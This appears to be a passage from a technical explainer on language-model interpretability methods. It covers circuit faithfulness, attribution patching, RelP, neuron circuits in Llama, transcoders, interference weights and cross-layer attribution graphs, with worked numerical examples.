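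### Scoring a whole circuit

Two measures test whether a proposed circuit accounts for a behaviour, both based on ablating many components at once. Let m(M) be the metric for the full model M, m(∅) the metric with every component ablated, m(C) the metric with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(M∖C) the metric with the circuit itself ablated. Then

circuit faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

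circuit completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

For example, suppose "has" leads "have" by 5 logits in the full model and by 1 when everything is ablated. With only the circuit running, the lead is 4.6, so the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. With only the circuit ablated, the lead is 1.4, so its completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. An ideal circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. The name "completeness" is confusing because a more complete circuit has a lower score.

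Both measures are necessary because components can be redundant. If two groups of neurons can each produce the right verb, a circuit containing only one group can have a faithfulness near 1. But its completeness will also be near 1, since the other group keeps working when the circuit is removed. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if components outside the circuit suppress the behaviour.

In small models, researchers can build such circuits using only interventions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) ranked the neurons of a small model, designed to be interpretable, by their measured effect on the probability of the word "eat", then searched for the best combinations. A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. In 14 of 15 further examples, the same method reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons.

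### Estimating effects with gradients

Testing each neuron separately takes too much compute in larger models. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at different token positions as different units, so a six-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B has about 2.75 million units. Testing them one at a time would take as many runs of the model for that prompt alone, and their training set had 300 pairs of prompts for each task.

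A gradient measures how fast the metric changes as an activation changes, and one backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all activations. Attribution patching uses them to approximate the effect of a swap:

attribution = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the other prompt) × gradient of the metric

The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are. If there is no second prompt, researchers can use zero as the baseline, and the attribution becomes activation × gradient.

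Activation and gradient together identify influential neurons better than either does alone. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly receive high scores together, then used ablation to test whether the groups accounted for part of the model's predictions on new text. When they scored neurons by activation × gradient, they found a group that passed the tests for 9.94% of prompts, compared with 6.31% for the gradient alone and 2.72% for the size of the activation alone. Groups with shuffled members reached 2.91%, so activation size alone did no better than this random baseline.

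A gradient-based estimate extends the current slope in a straight line, which can be misleading if the model's response is curved or has a threshold. Suppose component A contributes 3 to the pre-activation of a ReLU neuron and component B contributes −2, so the neuron's activation is 1. The slope with respect to A's contribution is 1, so A's attribution relative to zero is 3 × 1 = 3. But removing A only lowers the activation from 1 to 0, because a ReLU's output can't be negative.

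Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient along the path from the baseline to the actual activation:

attribution = (activation − baseline) × average gradient between the two

As A's contribution rises from 0 to 3, the gradient is 0 until the contribution reaches 2 and 1 after that. The average gradient is one-third, and multiplying it by 3 gives an attribution of 1, which is the true effect of removing A. In practice, researchers compute the gradient at a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points ending at 3, four lie above 2, so the estimate is 1.2. Each point requires its own backward pass.

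The method originally attributed a network's output to its inputs, with a guarantee that the attributions added up to the change in the output. Arora and colleagues list several adaptations for internal activations that do not necessarily keep this guarantee. In the example, moving B alone from 0 to −2 gives B an attribution of −2. With A's attribution of 1, the total is −1, although the neuron's activation is 1.

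### How RelP changes the gradient

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, and Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time. The model runs forward as usual, but the backward pass treats some of its nonlinear steps as if they were linear. For a model like Llama, this involves four changes:

1. The divisor in each normalization step counts as a constant.
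2. The attention weights count as constants, so gradients pass through the information a head moves but not through the computation that decided where it attends.
3. The gate's activation function, SiLU(g), equals g × s, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The factor s counts as a constant.
4. Where the model multiplies the gate's output by the up value, the gradient is divided by two.

These changes make the attributions add up to the output. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions explains why they otherwise wouldn't. If multiplying all of a function's inputs by c multiplies its output by cᵏ, then the products of each input and its gradient add up to k times the output, so the attributions add up to the output only if k is 1.

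Normalization has a k of 0, because doubling the whole stream leaves the normalized stream unchanged. Suppose one component writes 3 to the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream and another writes 4 to the second. For simplicity, let the divisor be the vector's length, 5. A neuron that reads the first coordinate gets 0.6. Multiplying each component's write by the ordinary gradient gives 0.384 for the first component and −0.384 for the second, for a total of 0. If the divisor is held constant, the first gets 0.6 and the second gets 0.

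For a gated neuron, k is 2 when s is held constant, because the activation is a product of the gate and up values. Without the halving, attribution would double at every gated MLP, making it 32 times too large on a path through five of them. Freezing s also corrects the slope of the gate. At g = 1, SiLU's output is 0.73 but its slope is 0.93, so without freezing, activation × gradient would overstate the gate's output by about 27%.

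Attributions can sum to the correct activation without matching the effect of removing each component. In the ReLU example, RelP assigns 3 to A and −2 to B, which sum to the correct activation of 1, but removing A would change the activation by 1, not 3. RelP also gives a component no credit for changing the normalization divisor, so it misses most of the influence of confidence neurons, and it gives a neuron no credit for making a head attend to the right word. It is therefore best suited to finding candidates for a researcher to test by ablation in the original model.

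RelP can be much better than ordinary gradients at finding candidates. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients, on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They checked each method's attributions against the measured effects of activation patching. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

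That near-zero correlation is an extreme case. Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on a public benchmark for finding circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs. The benchmark score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. In Llama 3.1, RelP and one of the methods based on ordinary gradients both scored 0.08 on average, while random selection scored 0.74. RelP's advantage seems to depend on the model and the type of component.

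### The agreement circuit in Llama

Arora and colleagues used these tools to compare neurons with other units. Their subject-verb agreement task had four kinds of prompt. The simplest were fragments like "The parents". The others put a relative clause or a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb, or tested the verb inside a relative clause. The metric was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. For each kind of prompt, they ranked the units by attribution on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-ranked, mean-ablated the rest and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

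With integrated gradients, computed in ten backward passes, neuron circuits were a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP eliminated the difference between neurons and SAE features, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

Neurons have this advantage over output coordinates partly because the top few neurons account for a larger share of the attribution. The important neurons also lie throughout the model, while the important output coordinates are concentrated in the last two layers.

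MLP activations remained the most compact of the model's own representations when the researchers used zero instead of a paired prompt as the attribution baseline, and when they replaced mean ablation with zero ablation. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, MLP activations again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and were competitive with SAE features.

This conflicts with an older result that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reproduced in Pythia-70M, where about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the behaviour but about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. The older comparison probably counted output coordinates as neurons, though the models also differ greatly in size.

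The 200 neurons are only part of what the model needs to predict a verb. Mean ablation preserves whatever the sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next, because the sentences follow fixed templates. The attention heads also keep running when MLP neurons are the units under study. The circuit therefore explains how MLPs handle the difference between singular and plural, given that the rest of the model works normally.

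The individual neurons fit this role fairly well. In prompts like "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" were mostly in the middle layers and represented whether the subject was singular or plural. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. The important neurons at "cars" were mostly in the last layers and related to the form of the upcoming verb. Information about the subject's number must therefore move from the subject to the last token.

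Yao and colleagues applied this approach to Pythia-1b. They used RelP to find candidate neurons, added a few that another method had identified, and removed those that made little difference. This left ten neurons at the subject, one attention head that carries the subject's number to the last token, and eight neurons at that token that affect the choice of verb. Some of those eight make the correct form less likely.

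The researchers measured how much the preference for the right verb shrank under mean ablation of the circuit, and how far it moved towards the other verb when they replaced the circuit's activations with those from the paired prompt. They didn't use faithfulness because it is hard to say what counts as "everything outside" a circuit, especially one with a single component. On the original prompts, the log-probability of the right verb exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.48 on average. Mean ablation reduced this difference to 0.76, a drop of 78%. Swapping the activations moved it to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to the −3.48 that the paired prompt would give.

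This circuit is much smaller than the one in Llama, but it explains less of the behaviour in a smaller model, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. The circuit worked about as well on 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, but failed on templates with an added adverb.

It also leaves part of the feature's origin unexplained. The researchers excluded the first MLP layer because ablating it at the subject damaged the model too broadly to be informative. They suggest that this layer may construct the number feature, in which case the ten subject neurons only amplify it and pass it on.

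### Direct effects and the edges between neurons

A list of neurons doesn't show which of them activated which others. For this, Arora and colleagues applied RelP to a neuron's activation instead of the model's output. For a source neuron s and a target neuron t,

edge(s → t) = activation of s × gradient of t's activation with respect to s

By default, the gradient includes every route from s to t. Suppose s contributes 2 to t's activation through paths that bypass other MLPs and another 3 by activating an intermediate neuron i, for a total effect of 5. A graph that contains i also has edges from s to i and from i to t, so an edge of 5 from s to t would count the indirect 3 twice.

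The solution is to stop the gradient at the MLPs in between by treating their outputs as constants in the backward pass. This leaves only the direct effect of 2, meaning the effect that doesn't pass through another MLP. It can still pass through attention heads, so the two neurons may be at different tokens.

The researchers then rescaled each edge to show how much of the final output it helps explain:

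flow(s → t) = edge(s → t) / activation of t × attribution of t

If t has an activation of 10 and contributes 4 logits to the output, the direct edge of 2 accounts for a fifth of those logits, or 0.8.

The edge test used the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions, which gave up to 500,000 possible pairs, and removed the edges with the smallest flows. RelP with stopped gradients did better than both integrated gradients and RelP without the stops, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

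These connections are far less sparse than the neurons. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores, but 100,000 edges among 1,000 neurons would give each neuron about a hundred incoming edges on average, too many for anyone to read the graph directly. Tracing how the neurons work together therefore requires either more pruning, which reduces faithfulness somewhat, or a way to group neurons with similar roles.

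### From Dallas to Austin

To answer the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs made of learned features. Arora and colleagues then looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, grouping neurons by hand.

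They used RelP to attribute the sum of the model's five highest logits to neurons, and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of it. Excluding 12 neurons that were active on every task left 257. From these, they chose 23 with particularly meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups. They multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4 and recorded the model's top answer.

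| Group | Neurons | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | yes |
| State | 6 | no |
| Dallas | 2 | yes |
| Texas | 2 | yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | yes |

The changes generally matched the labels. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still answered with a state capital, but of a different state. This is much stronger evidence than the labels alone, because changing a group of neurons that merely accompanied the computation would be unlikely to alter the answer so specifically. However, multiplying an activation by −4 reverses and magnifies it, which can push the model far from its normal states and give misleading results.

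One neuron in the "say a capital" group has an automated description about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers scaled this neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2 in 50 similar questions, and in most of them they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

The "state" group is harder to interpret. Its neurons passed the attribution threshold, but steering them left Austin on top. There are several possible reasons:

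- The attribution target was the sum of five logits. A neuron that raises all five equally gets a high attribution but doesn't change their order.
- The model may not need a general concept of "state" once "Dallas" has activated the neurons for Texas.
- Other neurons may do the same job, so that changing six of them isn't enough.
- Austin may have become much less likely without losing first place.

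Shilov and colleagues found a clear case of such redundancy in Llama's base model. Six neurons together make it follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They measured the damage from ablation by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities stay the same. With the six neurons intact and almost all others in their layers ablated, the divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing two particular neurons raised it to 0.65, also removing a third neuron raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. But redundancy varies between groups. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

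The model may therefore still use the "state" neurons, but only the other five groups have direct causal support. The evidence for the "state" group comes from its attributions and labels. A better test would ablate the "state" neurons together with their likely substitutes, and measure Austin's lead over specific alternative answers instead of looking only at the top answer.

Choosing the neurons by hand has other drawbacks. The selection left out 234 of the 257 neurons, and the steering experiments don't show how much those contribute to the answer. It favoured neurons whose descriptions fit an explanation the researchers already knew from the earlier study, so the close match between the two circuits is less surprising than it looks. The researchers also had to interpret some descriptions to group the neurons. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron whose description is mainly about Houston,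 and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". Another researcher might have grouped them differently. Someone would also have to repeat the selection and grouping for every new question.

Arora and colleagues excluded the 12 neurons that are always active, which makes the circuit easier to read, but the model may still depend on them. Shilov and colleagues kept such neurons running when they tested whether a group was sufficient. Three of the four neurons they kept in the "an" experiment are among those 12.

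*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automated the selection and grouping. For each neuron, the system records which input tokens the neuron's activation depends on and which output logits it affects. The system clusters neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models then describe the clusters. It produced 64 clusters for the state-capital questions.

On the Dallas question, the model gave Austin a probability of 96.5% before any ablation. Setting a cluster labelled "capital city first token" to zero made Texas the top answer, at 93.4%. Ablating the cluster "Dallas Texas" lowered Austin to 52.7% and raised Oklahoma to 22.1%. Ablating most of the other clusters one at a time had little effect, so the "state" group's result was not unusual.

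The researchers also compared automated descriptions of hand-picked groups with those of a human expert. They scored the descriptions by simulation, with the group's attributions in place of activations. The automated descriptions did about as well as the expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). However, the automated score was the best of 20 attempts, selected using the same scoring model. A person still had to choose the number of clusters.

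## Transcoders and the weights that connect features

An attribution measured on the Dallas question describes how the model handles that question. To learn what activates a unit in general, a researcher can repeat the measurement on many texts or look for a part of the calculation that is the same for all of them. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to isolate that constant part for learned features.

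### Why the link between two SAE features varies

Suppose one SAE feature before an MLP represents Polish surnames, and another after the MLP activates when the first one does. Ablating the first feature on one text can show that it affects the second on that text. It can't show whether an English surname would have the same effect, or whether the second feature sometimes stays inactive when a Polish surname is present.

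The difficulty is that the link passes through every neuron in the MLP, 3,072 of them in GPT-2 small. Suppose the surname feature adds 1 to the pre-activation of a ReLU neuron. If the rest of the stream contributes −2, the neuron is off with or without the feature, so the link through this neuron has a strength of 0. If the rest contributes 0.5, removing the feature lowers the neuron's activation by 1. Different combinations of neurons are on for different texts, so the strength of the whole link varies from text to text. An average over a corpus doesn't show how much the link matters on any particular text.

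### How a transcoder replaces the MLP

For an MLP input x, a transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z lists the features' activations. Each row of W_enc is one feature's read direction, and each column of W_dec is one feature's write direction. The language model stays frozen while researchers train the transcoder to minimize

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

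The first term penalizes errors in the output, the second penalizes activity, and λ sets the balance between the two. An SAE has the same equations, but the first term of its loss compares its output with its own input.

Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 features for each dimension of the stream, or 24,576 per layer in GPT-2 small, and trained on 60 million tokens. Transcoders have since grown, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes training on up to billions of tokens. Later transcoders often use a different activation function, such as JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless it passes a learned threshold, or Top-k, which keeps only the k largest activations. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced transcoders at about the same time as Dunefsky and colleagues, and combined them with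 SAEs to get a computation graph that is linear in the features.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether features that imitate a computation are harder to interpret than features that only describe a vector. They took 50 random features from a transcoder in Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's input, shuffled them, and looked for patterns in the text that activated each one. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Of these, 16 SAE features but only 6 transcoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. In three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also disrupted the model's predictions no more than SAEs with the same number of active features. The researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, so this comparison may favour transcoders.

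### A factor that varies and a factor that doesn't

Let a later feature have the read direction r and the bias b. When it is active, its activation is r · x + b, where x is the stream it reads. One of the vectors in that stream is the output of an earlier MLP. If a transcoder approximates this MLP well, its output can stand in for the real one:

r · MLP ≈ r · TC = Σᵢ zᵢ × (wᵢ · r) + r · b_dec

Here wᵢ is the write direction of earlier feature i, so that feature contributes

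zᵢ × (wᵢ · r)

The activation zᵢ depends on the text, but the dot product wᵢ · r is a fixed weight that a researcher can calculate without running the model.

Suppose a surname feature has the write direction (1, 2, 0) and a later citation feature has the read direction (0.5, 0.5, 1) and a bias of −2. The fixed weight between them is 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5. On one text, the surname feature has an activation of 2, so it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. If everything else in the stream contributes 1, the citation feature's pre-activation is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, and the feature is active. On another text, the surname feature has an activation of only 0.4. With the same weight, it contributes 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. If everything else again contributes 1, the pre-activation is 0.6 + 1 − 2 = −0.4, and the citation feature is off.

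Citations spread over several tokens, so the surname is usually at an earlier position and an attention head has to move it. A head multiplies what it moves by a fixed matrix, W_OV, and by an attention weight A that depends on the text. The contribution becomes

A × zᵢ × (W_OV wᵢ) · r

If the matrix turns (1, 2, 0) into (0.4, 0, 1), the fixed weight through this head is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. With an attention weight of 0.5 and the surname feature at 2, the contribution is 0.5 × 2 × 1.2 = 1.2. If the attention weight drops to 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.24. The formula takes the attention weight as given, so it leaves out why the head attended to the surname.

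The fixed weights must also be multiplied by a normalization factor that changes from token to token, and the sum does not include the transcoder's errors.

Neurons have fixed weights too, so the argument for using transcoders instead is that their features are easier to interpret, fewer of them are active at once, and each has one read direction, while a gated neuron has two. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron, so it is open to dispute how far they are an alternative to neurons.

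### Scoring the vocabulary

A token's embedding is also part of the stream, so its dot product with a read direction is another fixed weight. Calculating this for the whole vocabulary gives the feature's de-embedding:

scores = W_Eᵀ r

Each column of W_E is one token's embedding, and each score measures how strongly that token directly raises or lowers the feature's activation. Dunefsky and colleagues used these scores to identify the Polish-surname feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

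In later layers, much of a feature's input comes from other features, so its own de-embedding can miss most of that input. The researchers therefore looked for the first-layer features with the largest fixed weights to a later feature and de-embedded those. One seventh-layer feature was strongly connected to a first-layer feature for "kowski", "chenko" and "owicz" and to another for "Burnett", "Hawkins" and "Johnston". It therefore seemed to respond to surnames in general, which an ablation on one Polish name could not have shown.

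### Interpreting features without seeing the text

To test how much the weights reveal, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to interpret nine randomly chosen features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers without looking at any text that activated them. The researchers could see activations and trace contributions on a prompt, but they knew the prompt only by its number. This kept them from settling on an interpretation first and finding connections to support it afterward.

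Researchers traced one feature's strong activation at token 37 of prompt 5701. At that token, the main contributions came from first-layer features whose top de-embedding tokens were variants of a semicolon. Contributions from earlier tokens came from features for an opening parenthesis, surnames and years. Before reading the text, the researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. The text read "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

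Many of the feature's top examples had a comma before the year, but the trace showed no comma feature. The trace was correct, since removing the comma from "(Leisman, 1976;" only lowered the activation from 12.5 to 12.1.

Many first-layer features respond to single tokens, so knowing which ones are active can reveal most of a prompt. In seven of the nine studies, the researchers therefore also did not allow themselves to check which first-layer features were active.

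| Guess | What the text showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in citations | As guessed | Success |
| The word "All" | As guessed | Success |
| "Told" or "said" in an interview | As guessed | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | As guessed | Success |
| Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | As guessed | Success |
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
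| Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal language | The same, in any language | Mostly a success |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A broader feature of the local context | Failure |
| Biology as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

Five successes out of nine is a good result for guesses made without the text, but one of the five was a correct prediction that a feature would make little sense, and the researchers judged their own guesses.

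One mistaken guess involved the "caught" feature, which had strong connections from first-layer features for "captured" and "catch", although no such words appeared in its top examples. For "estimated", the guess matched many of the strongest activations but failed on weaker ones, much as descriptions based on top examples do.

The "caught" feature also revealed an error in the transcoders. Its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. A trace through those transcoders would explain why the feature responds to "caught", but would miss much of why it responds to the passive form and not the active.

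### The greater-than circuit

The researchers then applied transcoders to a behaviour that others had already traced with neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on numbers above 37. The earlier work had found that the eleventh layer's MLP is important for this.

Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of this form and looked at the features in that layer whose activations varied most. An attention head in the previous layer connects these to first-layer features, and the first-layer features with the largest fixed weights had two-digit numbers among their top tokens. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Each of the three most variable features was most active for the starting years where its output was useful, because it raised the logits of later years and lowered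 those of earlier ones. The layer may therefore work, at least approximately, through a few features that each cover a range of starting years.

To compare features with neurons, the researchers kept only the k features or neurons that varied most in this layer and set the rest to zero. They measured the probability of later years minus the probability of all other years. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match that. But performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all the years by about the same amount. They suggest that this nearly uniform rise may explain the drop. However, their metric uses probabilities among the years alone, so an exactly equal rise would not change it. The drop must therefore come from small differences in how much the feature raised each year's logit, or from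 its effect on normalization and the last layer. Even the complete transcoder did not fully match the original MLP.

The comparison also put neurons at a disadvantage. Setting a neuron to zero removes whatever it adds on every prompt, which is less of a problem for features that are usually at zero anyway. Variance is also a crude criterion for choosing neurons, and Arora and colleagues later found that the size of a neuron circuit depends heavily on how researchers choose them.

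These results date from 2024 and come from one of the smallest language models still used in research. They show that interpretations based on fixed weights can be correct, but nine features and one arithmetic comparison are too little evidence to tell how often they are.

### Automating descriptions from weights

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, turned the manual procedure into an automatic one called WeightLens and applied it to transcoders for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It works through the layers in order:

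1. Find the tokens with unusually high scores in a feature's de-embedding.
2. Find earlier features with unusually large fixed weights to this feature, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run each candidate token through the model by itself, and keep it only if the feature becomes active.

The surviving tokens are the description. No corpus or language model is necessary to produce it.

In step 2, "unusually large" means more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the weights from unrelated features followed a normal distribution, about 33 of the 24,576 features in each earlier layer of GPT-2 would pass that test by chance, so much of the selection depends on the third step.

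WeightLens found a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Coverage in Gemma and Llama was lowest in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. Features WeightLens couldn't describe also tended to get poor descriptions from methods based on the text that activates them, so they seem harder to describe in general.

Where WeightLens did produce descriptions, the researchers compared them with two sets based on activating text, in ten layers of Gemma. One measure, clarity, is high if a language model can use the description to write text that activates the feature. WeightLens scored higher than both alternatives in every layer, for example 0.71 against 0.50 and 0.53 in layer 21. Another measure, purity, is low if the feature also responds to things outside the description. WeightLens scored lower than both alternatives in every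 layer, for example 0.29 against 0.54 and 0.55 in layer 10. The tokens it lists do activate the feature, but other things often do too.

For example, a feature in layer 3 responds to the word "receptor" and to plotting commands in Python code. WeightLens found "receptor" and a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". But step 3 discarded those two words because they don't activate the feature by themselves, which removed the clue that it also responds to plotting commands.

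De-embeddings can also be wrong. The top tokens for one feature in Gemma's layer 20 were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The feature responds to the word "all", partly because of a feature in layer 18 whose de-embedding gives "all", "All" and "ALL". Tracing the connection back to layer 18 was more informative than de-embedding the layer 20 feature directly.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed a second method, CircuitLens, for features that depend on context. This method needs input text. It traces each activation through the attention heads, hides the tokens that contributed little, and groups the texts by the components responsible. A language model then describes each group. CircuitLens can also include the words a feature helps to produce. For example, one feature in layer 21 is active on "on" and on certain verbs. Those activations alone suggest little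 about the feature, but its main effect is to produce phrases such as "based on" and "the basis of".

CircuitLens had higher clarity than both alternatives in all ten layers when its examples were chosen from 2.3 billion tokens, but its purity was lower than theirs in all ten when it was used without WeightLens and with only 24 million tokens. Tracing contributions therefore makes better use of good examples but still needs them. No method's descriptions predicted well how changing a feature would affect the model's output, and nearly all average scores on this measure were below 0.15. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, since other features can compensate for a change to one.

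### Large weights that don't matter

"Penh" and "Gaulle" probably scored highly because of interference. A stream with 768 dimensions can't hold 24,576 perpendicular directions, so most pairs of features have a fixed, nonzero weight between them even if they are unrelated. In the smallest example of superposition, which stores two features as h = f − g, the weight from f to its own readout is 1 and the weight from g to that same readout is −1. The second weight is as large as the first, but it exists only because the two features share a dimension.

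In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied networks small enough that they knew which connections the task required. When they trained two copies from different starting points, the required weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. They presented these results as preliminary.

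In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found clear cases of interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", with "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight runs directly from the embedding to the logits, so it can't be an artefact of the transcoder.

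The researchers measured two properties of each weight. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove it, which is negative for a harmful weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities. For a weight w from a source with activation s to a token with probability p, this is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

Suppose s is 1. A weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0008. A weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.32, 400 times as much. The weight to "utions" is large, but other parts of the model make that token so improbable after "IN" that the weight hardly matters. Sorted by effectiveness, the top two tokens for "IN" are "T" and "E".

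Large weights can be helpful or misleading. A feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, which were helpful. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to Arabic script. A feature for line breaks in code received its largest positive weights from token positions. These weights were real, but a second path through attention cancelled them almost exactly.

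This small model has about 331 million fixed weights when it is written out as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of them while raising the loss by only 0.01 from 3.38, but that still leaves about 99 million. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, if only slightly. They estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the benefit, but even that is about 8 million connections for a model with one layer. Interference is therefore only part of what makes the weights hard to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a compact description of this model.

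Filtering also loses some of the advantage of fixed weights, because effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over a corpus. The filter keeps connections that are important on that kind of text and may remove some that matter elsewhere. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, a description without these weights would be least reliable on those inputs.

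## Attribution graphs across layers and token positions

Most fixed weights between features have no effect on a given text, because the features they connect are inactive there. A researcher studying a single prompt can therefore follow only the connections between active features. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for one target feature at a time, and Ameisen and colleagues extended the method to a whole prompt. Their attribution graph begins with the input tokens, includes the active features at every layer and token position, and ends with the model's prediction. They made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 18L, a small 18-layer research model.

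### Features that write to several layers

The graphs use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature has one read direction, which it applies to the residual stream at one layer. It has a separate write direction for the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP. If z₁ lists the activations of the features that read at layer 1, z₂ those at layer 2 and so on, the CLT approximates the output of the MLP in layer n as

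ŷₙ = D₁ₙ z₁ + D₂ₙ z₂ + … + Dₙₙ zₙ

The columns of D₁ₙ are the directions that layer-1 features write to layer n. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty on activity.

The extra write directions help because models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. One proposed reason is that the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so normalization shrinks whatever earlier layers wrote. Transcoders trained separately for each layer need a new feature for every such step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with per-layer transcoders had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them all with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but the chain it removed may have been part of the model's real computation.

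The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. When Ameisen and colleagues ran 18L with this CLT in place of all its MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard because they included only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up across layers, because each layer's features read a residual stream that earlier replacements have altered.

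### Making the replacement exact on one prompt

A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, normalization divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with the CLT.
3. Hold the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values.
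4. At each layer and token position, add the difference between the recorded MLP output and the CLT's approximation of it.

*DifFRACT* (2026) uses the same substitutions, with ordinary transcoders, to trace features in diffusion models. After these changes, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' activation thresholds.

Step 4 guarantees that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however bad the CLT is, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way. The outputs would match even if the CLT always output zero, because the added differences would then contain the whole output of every MLP.

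Two functions can be equal at one point and differ elsewhere. For example, x² and 2x + 3 both equal 9 at x = 3, but at x = 4 they equal 16 and 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges further away. But a Taylor approximation also has the right slope at that point, and the four steps don't ensure that the local replacement model does. Researchers have to change something in both models to find out whether the replacement responds as the original does.

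### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph has four types of node:

- **Embedding nodes** stand for the input tokens.
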